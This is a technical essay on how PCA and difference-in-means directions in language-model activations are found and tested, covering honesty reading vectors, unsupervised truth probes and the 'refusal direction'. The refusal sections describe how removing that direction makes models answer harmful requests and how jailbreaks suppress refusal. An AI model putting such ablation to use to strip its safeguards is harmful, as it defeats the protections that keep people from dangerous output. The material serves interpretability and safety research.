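If a researcher suspects that model size explains why two tests correlate, the partial correlation gives the correlation that remains after removing what size predicts. For tests x and y and a suspected confound z, it is

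r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose ten tests correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.7 with the logarithm of model size. The partial correlation between any two tests, controlling for size, is (0.6 − 0.49)/0.51, or 0.22. To adjust the whole table, the researcher regresses each column on log size and runs PCA on the residuals. PC1's share of the variance falls from 64% to 29%.

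Whether most of the first component was "just size" depends on how size affects the scores. Suppose larger models are more able, with a correlation of 0.9 between size and ability, and each test correlates at 0.8 with ability and otherwise measures only noise. The tests then correlate at 0.64 with each other and 0.72 with size. Adjusting for size reduces the correlation between tests to 0.25, even though they correlated only because they all measure ability. The adjustment removes most of the variation in ability because size caused it, and leaves only the variation among models of equal size.

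The same three correlations could arise if size raised each score through a separate mechanism and some unrelated factor linked the tests. The formula gives 0.25 in both cases, so choosing between them requires other evidence. This problem is unavoidable with benchmarks, since developers make models larger to make them more capable.

Adjustment can also remove too little, because researchers may measure a confound imprecisely or not at all. Suppose release date fully explains a correlation of 0.5 between two tests, but the researcher has only a proxy that correlates at 0.8 with the true date. The partial correlation is then 0.26 instead of zero, and someone could easily mistake the remainder for a shared ability.

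Controlling for a suspected artifact sometimes raises a correlation. Contreras found that self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings, but only at 0.18 with human ratings. He suspected that answer length and formatting might explain the link with the judges. When he controlled for both, along with exclamation marks, the correlation with the judges rose to 0.67. This makes those surface features an unlikely explanation, but the judges' ratings and the questionnaires may still both reflect some other quality that he didn't measure.

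### Subtracting a background

Partial correlation needs a number for the confound in every row. When the nuisance is something like the topic of a text, it may be easier to collect examples of it. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, use two datasets: a target, which contains the variation of interest along with the nuisance, and a background, which contains only the nuisance. If C_X and C_Y are their covariance matrices, contrastive PCA finds the unit-length direction v that maximises

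v′C_X v − α v′C_Y v

This is the target variance minus α times the background variance. The solution is the eigenvector of C_X − αC_Y with the largest eigenvalue. With α = 0, the method is ordinary PCA on the target. As α grows, the solution shifts toward directions in which the background varies little.

To demonstrate the method, Abid and colleagues superimposed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass. The first two ordinary principal components mostly reflected the grass, and the two digits overlapped. With other photographs of grass as the background data and α = 2, the images formed two clusters, one for each digit. Using pictures of bicycles or sky as the background data worked about as well, because their pixels vary together in similar ways.

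The direction the method returns depends on α. Suppose the topic direction has a variance of 10 in both datasets, the concept direction has 3 in the target and 1 in the background, and a third direction, which is only noise, has 1 in the target and 0 in the background. The method returns the topic direction when α is below 0.78, the concept direction when α is between 0.78 and 2, and the noise direction when α is above 2. Abid and colleagues therefore try 40 values and show the user a few representative results. That is reasonable for exploration, but it gives a researcher several chances to find the expected pattern, so the researcher should test the chosen direction on new data.

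Contrastive PCA could be applied to activations by using a mixture of honest and dishonest statements as the target and honest statements on the same topics as the background. It would then favour directions that vary more in the target than in the background. If the dishonest statements were also longer or more emotional, the resulting direction could represent length or emotion instead of honesty.

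### Predicting what was left out

If the first component represents a general ability, it should predict scores on tests that were not used to calculate it. To check this, the researcher computes PC1 without one test, fits the relation between PC1 and that test on some of the models, and predicts the scores of the rest. The centring and scaling must also use only the models used for fitting. The predictions will look better than they are if the remaining tests include near-copies of the omitted one, or if closely related models fall on both sides of the split.

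If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, PC1 of nine of them correlates with the tenth at 4.5/√45, or 0.67. That would be a useful prediction, but if the tests correlate only because of release date, the date alone predicts the tenth test slightly better, at 0.71. The right benchmark for PC1 is therefore a prediction from the suspected confound, not just the average score.

Predicting beyond the range of the data is harder. Spangher and colleagues refitted each curve without its most capable model, then predicted that model's score. The median error was 0.062, or 9% of the true value, compared with 0.075 for a straight line and 0.149 for the average of the other models, so the curves had some predictive value. But the predictions were too high for 72% of the criteria, and an S-shaped curve fitted to every criterion did better, with an error of 0.051.

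Predictions are most informative when competing interpretations of a component imply different results. Whether PC1 is interpreted as general ability or model size, larger models should do well on a new test. But if two models are the same size and one scores higher on PC1, only the general ability interpretation predicts that it will do better on the test.

### Intervening on the model

Researchers can also test a direction in activations by changing the activations themselves. In steering, they replace the activations h at some layer with h + cv, where v is a unit-length direction and c sets the strength, or with h − (v′h)v, which removes the direction. The model then continues from the altered activations. Suppose PC1 seems to represent capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. If it does, adding the direction should make capitulation more common,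 and removing it should make it rarer.

Any sufficiently large change can disrupt a model, so the effect of PC1 needs a baseline. The simplest is to repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and on the same prompts. If PC1 were no different from a random vector, it would have a larger effect than all 19 random vectors in a test about one time in twenty. But this baseline is easy to beat, because a random vector barely overlaps with any direction the model uses. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/64. Other leading components, or the difference in means between two arbitrary groups of texts, make a stricter comparison because activations vary more along them.

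Many directions can produce a large steering effect, even when the behaviour depends on only one. Suppose the rate of capitulation depends on the activations h only through w′h, for some unit-length direction w. Adding cv changes w′h by c times the cosine of the angle between v and w. A direction 60 degrees away from w has half the effect, and doubling c makes up the difference. Two directions at right angles to each other, each at 45 degrees to w, both have 71% of w's effect. Successful steering therefore shows only that v overlaps with something that influences the behaviour. To claim that v is the best or only direction, a researcher has to search for others.

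Successful steering doesn't show that a direction has been named correctly. Steering along a direction for general agreement would also make capitulation more common, and a direction that made answers shorter or less confident might do the same. The researcher can distinguish capitulation from general agreement by including users whose objections are correct. A direction for general agreement should make the model accept those corrections more often too, whereas a direction specific to capitulation should not. A failure to steer is also ambiguous, because the layer or the strength may be wrong, or the model may represent the concept without using it for that behaviour.

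A score table contains no activations to alter, but researchers can still run controlled experiments. They can train a model on one behaviour and measure the others, or change the judge, which takes fewer resources. If two judges with unrelated biases score the same answers, researchers can correlate the first judge's scores for one behaviour with the second judge's scores for another. Correlations that came entirely from one judge's bias will vanish, while those that reflect the models' answers should remain.

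## Does PCA of activations find the concept the researcher had in mind?

If researchers could find a direction for honesty in a language model's activations, they could monitor the model by measuring how far its activations lie along that direction, and steer it by adding the direction to the activations. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) proposed a simple way to find such directions with PCA, and several software libraries have since adopted it. Whether PC1 matches the intended concept depends mostly on what else differs between the texts used to find it and on whether the software centres the data.

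### From contrast pairs to a "reading vector"

The first step is to write texts that bring out the concept. For truthfulness, Zou and colleagues put each question and answer into a template that ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". For honesty, they use contrast pairs, in which the model processes the same statement once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one.

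They then record the activations at one layer, by default at the last token (a token is a word or word fragment), and subtract the activations for one member of each pair from those for the other. They scale each difference to length 1 and run PCA on 5 to 128 of them. They call PC1 the "reading vector" and score a new text by taking the dot product of its activations with this vector.

The method did well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Reading vectors picked the right answer 57% to 61% of the time on average across three Llama 2 chat models, depending on which examples went into the PCA. Choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability scored 32%, and having the model rate each answer's truthfulness scored 47%. But with one set of examples, the 13-billion-parameter model reached 49.6%, slightly below the 50.3% from its own ratings.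 Zou and colleagues computed the vectors without labels, but they used a few labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer.

These results make it likely that PC1 was related to correctness, probably because the template stops right before the model judges the answer. But other things also affect the activations there. When the prompt included a random guess from the user, the largest model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 77.2% to 59.8% with the reading vector, and from 71.8% to 59.1% with the model's own ratings. On a dataset about which of two situations is more pleasant, the reading vector held up better than the ratings.

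The name "honesty" is harder to justify. Ryan Greenblatt, in *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering in "The road to honest AI"*, guesses that the honesty vector picks up whether the model thinks the text contains lying, which isn't quite the same as whether the model itself is lying. He also notes that the Representation Engineering paper has no case in which ordinary classifiers trained on activations fail and its method clearly works.

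One of the paper's main illustrations compares a model that admits to copying homework with a model that lies to the police about a killing. The dishonesty readings are higher in the second text, but its subject is also more serious. In a better-matched example, a student who has thrown out the teacher's gradebook has to report a grade, and the readings rise when an added incentive leads the model to lie about the grade.

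### What the algebra predicts

Let dᵢ be the activation difference for pair i, m the mean of these differences, and S their covariance matrix. Without centring, PCA uses the average of dᵢdᵢ′, which equals

mm′ + S

Here m is the consistent difference between the two sides, and S contains the variation from pair to pair. If m is at right angles to the main sources of variation, PC1 points along m only when |m|² plus the variance along m exceeds the largest variance in any other direction.

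Suppose honest and dishonest answers differ by 2 units along a concept direction in every pair, which gives a squared mean difference of 4. The answers also differ randomly in length, with a variance of 9 along a perpendicular direction. PC1 is then the length direction, which accounts for 9/13, or 69%, of the total. The difference in means points exactly along the concept direction, because the length differences average out to zero. PC1 would switch to the concept direction if the mean difference along it rose above 3 units.

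Zou and colleagues scale each difference to a norm of 1, which helps somewhat because it reduces the influence of pairs with a large gap in length. If the length differences in the example follow a normal distribution, scaling leaves the concept with 53% of the total and length with 47%, so PC1 becomes the concept. If the length variance is 16 instead of 9, length has 56% and the concept 44%, so PC1 is length again.

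Centring has a much larger effect, because it removes mm′ and leaves only S. In the example, it removes the concept from the data entirely. The concept could survive centring only if its strength varied from pair to pair, and to be the first component it would have to vary more than length does. This is easy to overlook because standard PCA software centres automatically. panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (2024), adapted from Zou and colleagues' code, recentres the data before running PCA and uses the labels only to set the sign.

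For behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues avoid the problem by reversing the sign of every other difference. Half the differences then have mean m and half have mean −m, so the overall mean is close to zero and centring removes almost nothing. The covariance matrix is therefore again mm′ + S. The same algebra may explain why, as they observed, shuffling the pairs before subtraction increases the variance that PCA captures. If shuffling mixes up which text comes first, it moves the mean difference into the variance.

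Careful pairing also helps PCA find the intended concept. Suppose half the texts are honest and half are dishonest, their group means differ by m, and the largest nuisance variance within each group is λ. If a researcher pairs texts at random, half the pairs contain two texts of the same kind and carry no signal. The differences between paired texts then have a signal variance of |m|²/2 and a nuisance variance of 2λ, so |m|² must exceed 4λ for the first component to pick out honesty. Matching each honest text with a similar dishonest one cancels much of the nuisance. If the nuisance correlates at 0.9 within pairs, its variance in the differences falls to 0.2λ, and |m|² only has to exceed that.

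The difference in means can also miss the concept. Suppose the honest answers in the first example are also longer on average, which shifts their mean by 2 units along the length direction. The difference in means now lies halfway between the concept and length directions, 45 degrees from each. PC1 is worse, at 69 degrees from the concept. Collecting more pairs doesn't help either method, because the bias is in the average itself.

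A researcher can remove this bias by matching the answers for length. They can also regress the activation differences on the length differences and keep the intercept, which estimates the activation difference between two answers of equal length. In the example, the intercept recovers the concept direction.

### Two bugs in repeng

Theia Vogel's *repeng* (2024) is a Python library that computes steering vectors in under a minute and includes some code from Zou and colleagues' repository. In *Two bugs in repeng*, the blogger bamdad describes using it to build a vector for a single concept, such as oceans. The positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans." and the negative prompts asked about other things. One of the library's methods, pca_diff, subtracts the negative activations from the positive ones and runs PCA on the result.

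With a constant positive prompt, all the variation in these differences comes from the negative prompts. Centring removes the average difference, which is the only part that contains information about oceans. PC1 must then equal the first component of the negative activations alone, and bamdad measured a cosine of 1.000 between the two at every layer. PC1 was also unstable. Vectors computed from two halves of the data had a cosine of about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the difference in means.

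bamdad limits his complaint to constant positive prompts. But the algebra applies whenever every difference runs from negative to positive and the software centres the data. With varied positive prompts, PC1 can still line up with the concept if some prompts evoke it much more strongly than others, so a vector from pca_diff may work well in ordinary use. It works then because of the variation in the concept's strength, not because of the average difference that the user probably had in mind. llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, has a similar tool that offers the mean as an alternative to PCA.

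The second bug is that identical inputs can give different vectors. For activations with more than 500 dimensions, the library's PCA routine uses a randomised approximation without a fixed seed. This hardly matters for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones bamdad found cosines between runs of 0.52 (vectors 59 degrees apart) to 0.90. He reported both bugs to the library's developers and proposed using the exact solver.

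The exact solver makes the result repeatable, but the direction may still be unreliable. A randomised solver varies this much mainly when the first two eigenvalues are close together. In that case, a slightly different set of prompts could also change PC1's direction a lot, so the researcher should bootstrap the vector even after fixing the bug.

### The search for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already used contrast pairs for a more ambitious purpose. They wanted to find out what a model knows even when its answers are false, and without using any correct answers to find it. They took yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and completed each one once with "Yes" and once with "No". The activation difference for question i is then roughly

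dᵢ = y + tᵢv + noise

where y is the effect of the word "Yes" rather than "No", and v is the effect of a true answer rather than a false one. The sign tᵢ is 1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no.

Centring is right in this design because it removes y, which is of no interest, and leaves tᵢv. That term adds |v|² to the variance along the truth direction if yes and no are each correct half the time. If 90% of the correct answers were yes, tᵢ would average 0.8 and truth would add only 0.36|v|². Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which a researcher can't do without knowing the answers.

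The main method of Burns and colleagues, contrast-consistent search (CCS), doesn't use PCA. It trains a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, to give the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question probabilities that add up to 1 and are far from 0.5. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a classifier trained with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy stayed above 82%.

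Burns and colleagues also found that PC1 of the centred differences often works as a truth direction. In *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, Emmons (2023) argued that this simpler method does about 97–98% as well as CCS on the original experiments. If so, CCS works mostly because of the contrast pairs, not the logic of its training objective.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, went further and proved that the objective isn't specific to knowledge. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions an animal, a probe can give the "Yes" version probability h and the "No" version 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1 and each is always 0 or 1, so the probe achieves the best possible score. The proof doesn't establish that training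 will find such a probe, but the paper's experiments address that question.

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, process film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". They ended a random half of the prompts with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". PCA identified the sentiment of the reviews well with the ordinary prompts. With the extra words, its accuracy on sentiment dropped to chance (50%), and it separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. The results of CCS varied with its random starting point, and in many of the 50 runs it separated the two words perfectly.

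Both texts in a pair end with the same extra word, so any fixed effect of the word cancels when they are subtracted. For the word to affect the difference, the network must represent "positive" and "negative" differently depending on the word that follows. This adds a term hᵢu to the formula, where hᵢ is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". If u and v are at right angles, PC1 points along whichever is longer, whether or not it represents truth.

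A less artificial distractor had the same effect. In the second experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly positive or negative. PCA and the other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a plot of the first three components, the activations formed two large groups by Alice's opinion, with smaller groups by sentiment inside them, so the model had represented the sentiment, but less prominently.

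In a third experiment, the prompt conveyed Alice's general attitude but not her opinion of each text. On texts about companies, almost half the CCS runs still learned to predict her opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have similar problems, especially confusing a model's knowledge with that of a character it is simulating. They have strong evidence that such problems can occur, but weaker evidence of how often they do. They concede that "Banana" is a drastic intervention. The Alice prompt is also rather emphatic, and a model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. In an ordinary dataset, truth might well be the most prominent difference, as it seems to have been in many of Burns and colleagues' tests.

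A team at the research group EleutherAI gave a partial defence of PCA. If A and B are the scores of the "Yes" and "No" versions along some direction, the variance of their difference is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

PCA on the differences between a statement's activations and its negation's looks for directions where scores vary widely and a high score for one version goes with a low score for the other. A consistent reasoner's beliefs have this property, because confidence in a statement implies doubt about its negation. The feature "agrees with Alice" also has it, because Alice's opinion can match only one of the two versions.

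The team then combined PCA with other requirements, such as that a direction give paraphrases of a statement the same score. They tested the resulting directions on models trained to answer truthfully when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. They fitted each direction on easy questions with Alice and tested it on harder ones with Bob. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a direction scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 by chance.

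Over all layers, the best settings reached 0.648, the difference in means 0.63 and the PCA method 0.611. The EleutherAI team calls this side of the project largely unsuccessful. The difference in means used labels and barely did better than PCA, which suggests that a lack of labels wasn't the main obstacle.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a more direct remedy for distractors. It sorts the data into clusters and normalises the activations within each one. If the clusters match the distractor, the average difference is y + u in the "Banana" cluster and y − u in the "Shed" cluster. Subtracting each cluster's average removes y and u, and leaves tᵢv. The method needs clusters that separate the data by the distractor but not by the truth. If a cluster contained only questions whose answer is yes, the subtraction would remove v as well.

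### PCA against simpler methods

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts in two small Gemma models. Each concept had 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without. The detection score is the AUROC on new texts. For steering, another model rated the answers on whether they contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the three ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 2.

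| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The difference in means clearly beats PCA at both tasks, but the comparison puts PCA at a disadvantage. The version in the last row uses only texts that contain the concept and subtracts their average, so it has no information about how they differ from the other texts. Wu and colleagues found no significant change when they included the other texts. The paired version draws its pairs at random from all the tokens in the training texts, and in that case the squared signal has to exceed four times the nuisance variance. Neither result is strong evidence against PCA on matched contrast pairs.

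There are also reasons to be cautious about the high detection scores. Counting words scores 0.914, so a text's vocabulary is almost enough to detect most of these concepts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts with the concept and the Gemma model wrote those without it, so the difference in means could include a difference in style between the two models. Style can't explain the whole detection score, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote some of the harder test texts without the concept, which use a related word in another sense.

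The linear probe detects the concept almost as well as the difference in means but steers worse than PCA, possibly because a probe can give weight to activation dimensions that only help it cancel out noise. These dimensions improve classification, but adding them to the activations doesn't introduce the concept. The best direction for monitoring a model may therefore be a poor one for changing its behaviour.

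Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, tested steering on three safety problems in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each method by dividing its effect on the target behaviour by its typical effect on other behaviours. When the goal was to make models answer harmful requests, methods based on the difference in means scored far higher. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of them scored 6.50, compared with 0.53 for PCA and −0.28 for Zou and colleagues' method.

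For the other two problems, the ranking depends on the model. PCA had the best ratio for reducing hallucination in Llama, 1.71 compared with 0.31 for the same difference-in-means method. Zou and colleagues' method was best at reducing bias in the Gemma and Qwen models, although no method reduced bias by much.

Much of the gap on harmful requests probably arises because the two strong methods remove a direction from the activations, whereas PCA adds one. Siu and colleagues also tested a method that, like PCA, adds a direction at a single layer, but computes it as a difference in means. Its ratios for harmful requests on the three models were 0.00, 0.87 and 0.16, about as low as PCA's −0.25, 0.53 and 0.19. The two methods also differ in their prompts and in which tokens they alter, but the difference in means seems to have little advantage here without the removal step.

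Even a good average direction can fail on individual prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Joschka Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The steering vectors from all seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between test examples and was often reversed. Steering worked better when the activation differences of the training pairs pointed in similar directions.

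The algebra gives a rough estimate of that agreement. If tr S is the total variance of the differences, the typical cosine between two of them is about

|m|²/(|m|² + tr S)

In the example with a squared signal of 4 and a length variance of 9, this ratio is 4/13, or 0.31. A researcher can calculate it before steering anything, and a low value is a good reason to expect unreliable results. A high value is weaker evidence of reliable results, because a difference in length can raise it. If the honest answers are also longer by 2 units on average, the ratio rises to 8/17, or 0.47, but length now accounts for half of the squared difference in means.

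## Is refusal a single direction?

Chat models decline many kinds of requests, including requests for weapon-making instructions and questions they have no way to answer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a harmful request. They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, rather than a principal component, and they selected it partly for its effect on refusals.

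Arditi and colleagues tested the direction's causal role by changing models' activations. Removing the direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction barely changed most scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, though accuracy on TruthfulQA fell, perhaps because some of its questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories. The one clear exception was Llama 2 models with their default safety instructions in the prompt, which still gave no harmful answer to most requests after the direction was removed.

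Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They also say that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or have no simple meaning.

### What the contrast mixes together

The harmful instructions came from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from a general set of tasks, so the two sets differ in topic and wording as well as harmfulness. The models also refused nearly all of the first set and answered nearly all of the second. The activations came from just before the reply, so they could already reflect whether it would open with "I'm sorry" or "Sure". The difference between the two sets' mean activations combines all of these differences.

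To separate harmfulness from refusal, a researcher needs harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Suppose harmfulness adds a vector H to the activations and refusal adds a vector R. The usual contrast, refused harmful requests minus accepted harmless ones, gives H + R. If H and R are perpendicular and equally long, this sum is 45 degrees from each. Subtracting accepted requests from refused ones gives R alone when the requests are all harmless or all harmful.

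*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) made these comparisons in Gemma 2 9B. The two estimates of R should have matched, but their cosine was only 0.28. The usual contrast had a cosine of 0.47 with the estimate from harmful requests and 0.10 with the one from harmless requests. So in this model, the usual direction has little to do with wrongly refusing harmless requests, and "harm" might be a better name for it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the harmful requests that the model accepts may be less obviously harmful than those it refuses, and because the classifier that labelled the replies sometimes counted a request for clarification as a refusal.

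### Judging harm and declining to answer

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for harmfulness and refusal at different places in the prompt. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's instruction. When the model accepted a harmful request, the activations at the last token of the instruction were closer to those of other harmful requests, but at the last formatting token they were closer to those of accepted harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The activations thus seem to reflect harmfulness first and, a few tokens later, whether the model will refuse.

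Zhao and colleagues also raise another explanation. The later token might represent harmfulness too, but wrongly, and the model might accept a harmful request because it mistakes it for a harmless one. To test this, they added a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because the right answer to a harmful request now sounds like agreement.

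For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is ambiguous, because a direction that promoted words of refusal would also produce "No". The bomb-making example in Zhao and colleagues' slides is more informative. There, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely. The harmfulness direction can't simply promote agreement, because without the added question it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

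These results are much stronger evidence for separate representations of harm and refusal than the low cosine between the two directions. That cosine was about 0.1 in Llama 2, but the directions came from different tokens, and activations can differ between tokens for many reasons. The results also conflict with those from Gemma. A refused harmless request with a cosine of 0.10 to the usual contrast lies closer to the accepted harmless requests than to the refused harmful ones, unless it is at least five times as far from the accepted requests as the refused harmful ones are. Zhao and colleagues found that refused harmless requests lay closer to the refused harmful ones at the last formatting token in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. The meaning of a "refusal direction" may therefore depend on the model, or on which mistaken refusals the researchers collected.

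*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports similar evidence from OLMo 3 7B. Removing the model's refusal direction lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely affected its moral judgements (0.73 against 0.75). Swapping parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs showed that refusal depended on a narrow harm signal, and that about three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the directions that represent moral content. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusal seemed to draw on moral content more broadly.

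Reblitz-Richardson reads too much into the cosine of 0.10 between OLMo's refusal and moral-judgement directions, which he interprets as active separation. But activations at the token where he measured the directions effectively vary along only about 15 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in 15 dimensions is typically about 1/√15, or 0.26, in magnitude, and is below 0.10 roughly 30% of the time.

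If harm and refusal are separate directions, a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found that this happens with some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They used the harmfulness signal to detect such prompts. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, it was 75% accurate in Qwen 2, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the two directions together to make it harder for attacks to suppress refusal.

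### Why one control direction is not a whole mechanism

A single direction can control refusal even if the model represents many reasons for refusing. Let p(h) be the probability of refusal when the activations are h. For a small step of size c along a unit-length direction v,

p(h + cv) ≈ p(h) + c g′v

where g is the gradient, the direction in which p rises fastest. Every smooth quantity has a gradient wherever it is changing, however complicated the process behind it. Finding one direction that raises the refusal rate is therefore unsurprising. The stronger claim is that g points the same way for all requests.

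One direction can work on every request even if refusal is not a single direction. Suppose there are four kinds of request, each with its own gradient, and the four gradients are perpendicular and equally long. Their average has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, so a step along the average has to be twice as long as a step along a request's own gradient to have the same effect. With 11 kinds of request, it has to be 3.3 times as long.

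Removing a direction is a stricter test than adding one, because a researcher can't make up for a poor match by increasing the strength. If a request produces a signal only along its own gradient, removing a direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with that gradient removes only 0.5², or 25%, of the signal. This might still change the reply if the model was close to answering. But if removal works on many kinds of request, those requests probably share more than a common average. Arditi and colleagues showed that removal works, but only for harmful requests. Their result supports a shared control for safety refusals but leaves open whether other refusals share it.

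### Cones and independent directions

A difference in means yields one direction by construction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched directly for directions that affect refusal, and then for whole regions of such directions. The regions are cones, made up of all the sums

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ

in which b₁ to bₖ are perpendicular directions of length 1, no λ is negative and at least one is positive. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from it and measured the effect of removing each one.

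They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone have less and less effect as its dimension grows, so five isn't a sharp limit. The effect fades sooner in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

The success of removal makes it less likely that the cones are a by-product of a single control direction. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the same gradient, so adding any of them would increase refusals even if refusal had only one control direction. But removing one of the five would take away only 20% of a signal along that gradient.

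Perpendicular directions can also belong to the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, but removing either one made the other weaker in later layers. Those layers compute their output from all the earlier activations, so they can turn a change along one direction into a change along the other. This led Wollschläger and colleagues to propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Let h be the normal activations at a layer, and let h₋ᵤ and h₋ᵥ be the activations there when u or v has been absent from all the layers so far. The directions u and v are representationally independent if

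cos(h, u) = cos(h₋ᵥ, u) and cos(h, v) = cos(h₋ᵤ, v)

at every layer under study. In other words, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the activations express the other.

The search found several refusal directions that nearly met this condition with one another and with the difference in means. Removing any one of them had much more effect than removing a random direction, although each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together increased the effect.

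This is the best evidence against a literal reading of the single-direction claim. If removing u stops a refusal while v stays as strong as before, then v's presence is not enough to make the model refuse. It is weaker evidence that the model has several separate reasons to refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which they had generated using the difference in means. The directions could therefore be different ways of producing the same few opening words. The search also enforced independence only at the last token of harmful instructions, so the directions might interact elsewhere.

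### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues varied the reason for refusing. They collected 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests for professional advice, questions that treat the model as a person, and requests that are incomplete or need abilities the model lacks. For each set, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

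In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the 11 directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Sampling error can't explain the differences, since directions from separate samples of the same kind had cosines of about 0.98. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for missing information or abilities.

The design could produce a cosine of 0.5 even without a partly shared representation of refusal, because ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting the mean of the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the means of all the prompt sets, including the harmless one, are scattered at random around a common centre, at equal distances from it. In a high-dimensional space, they point in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre. If mᵢ is the mean of set i and b is the harmless mean, both measured from the centre, the dot product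 of mᵢ − b and mⱼ − b is about |b|², and each difference has a squared length of about 2|b|², so their cosine is about 0.5.

The similarities within the safety cluster are more convincing. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes have a cosine of 0.92, far above this baseline. The direction for exaggerated caution, which had its own harmless prompts, has a cosine of 0.72 with the direction for help with crimes.

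Topic could also explain the differences. Joad and colleagues labelled the prompts by topic and found that every kind of refusal covered many topics. They then rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, and computed new directions. Steering with one of these directions raised the number of replies that cited the model's limited abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five changed the number of replies of the intended kind by between −3 and +7. These results show that a direction can reflect more than the topic, but not that it usually captures the reason for refusing.

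The 11 directions point different ways, but they had nearly the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them strongly enough. Each made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones, in a test set balanced so that Gemma otherwise refused 50% of each. However, differences between the directions would be hard to see when refusal rates are this close to 100%. At a moderate strength, the share of harmless requests Gemma refused ranged from 47% to 100%, depending on the direction.

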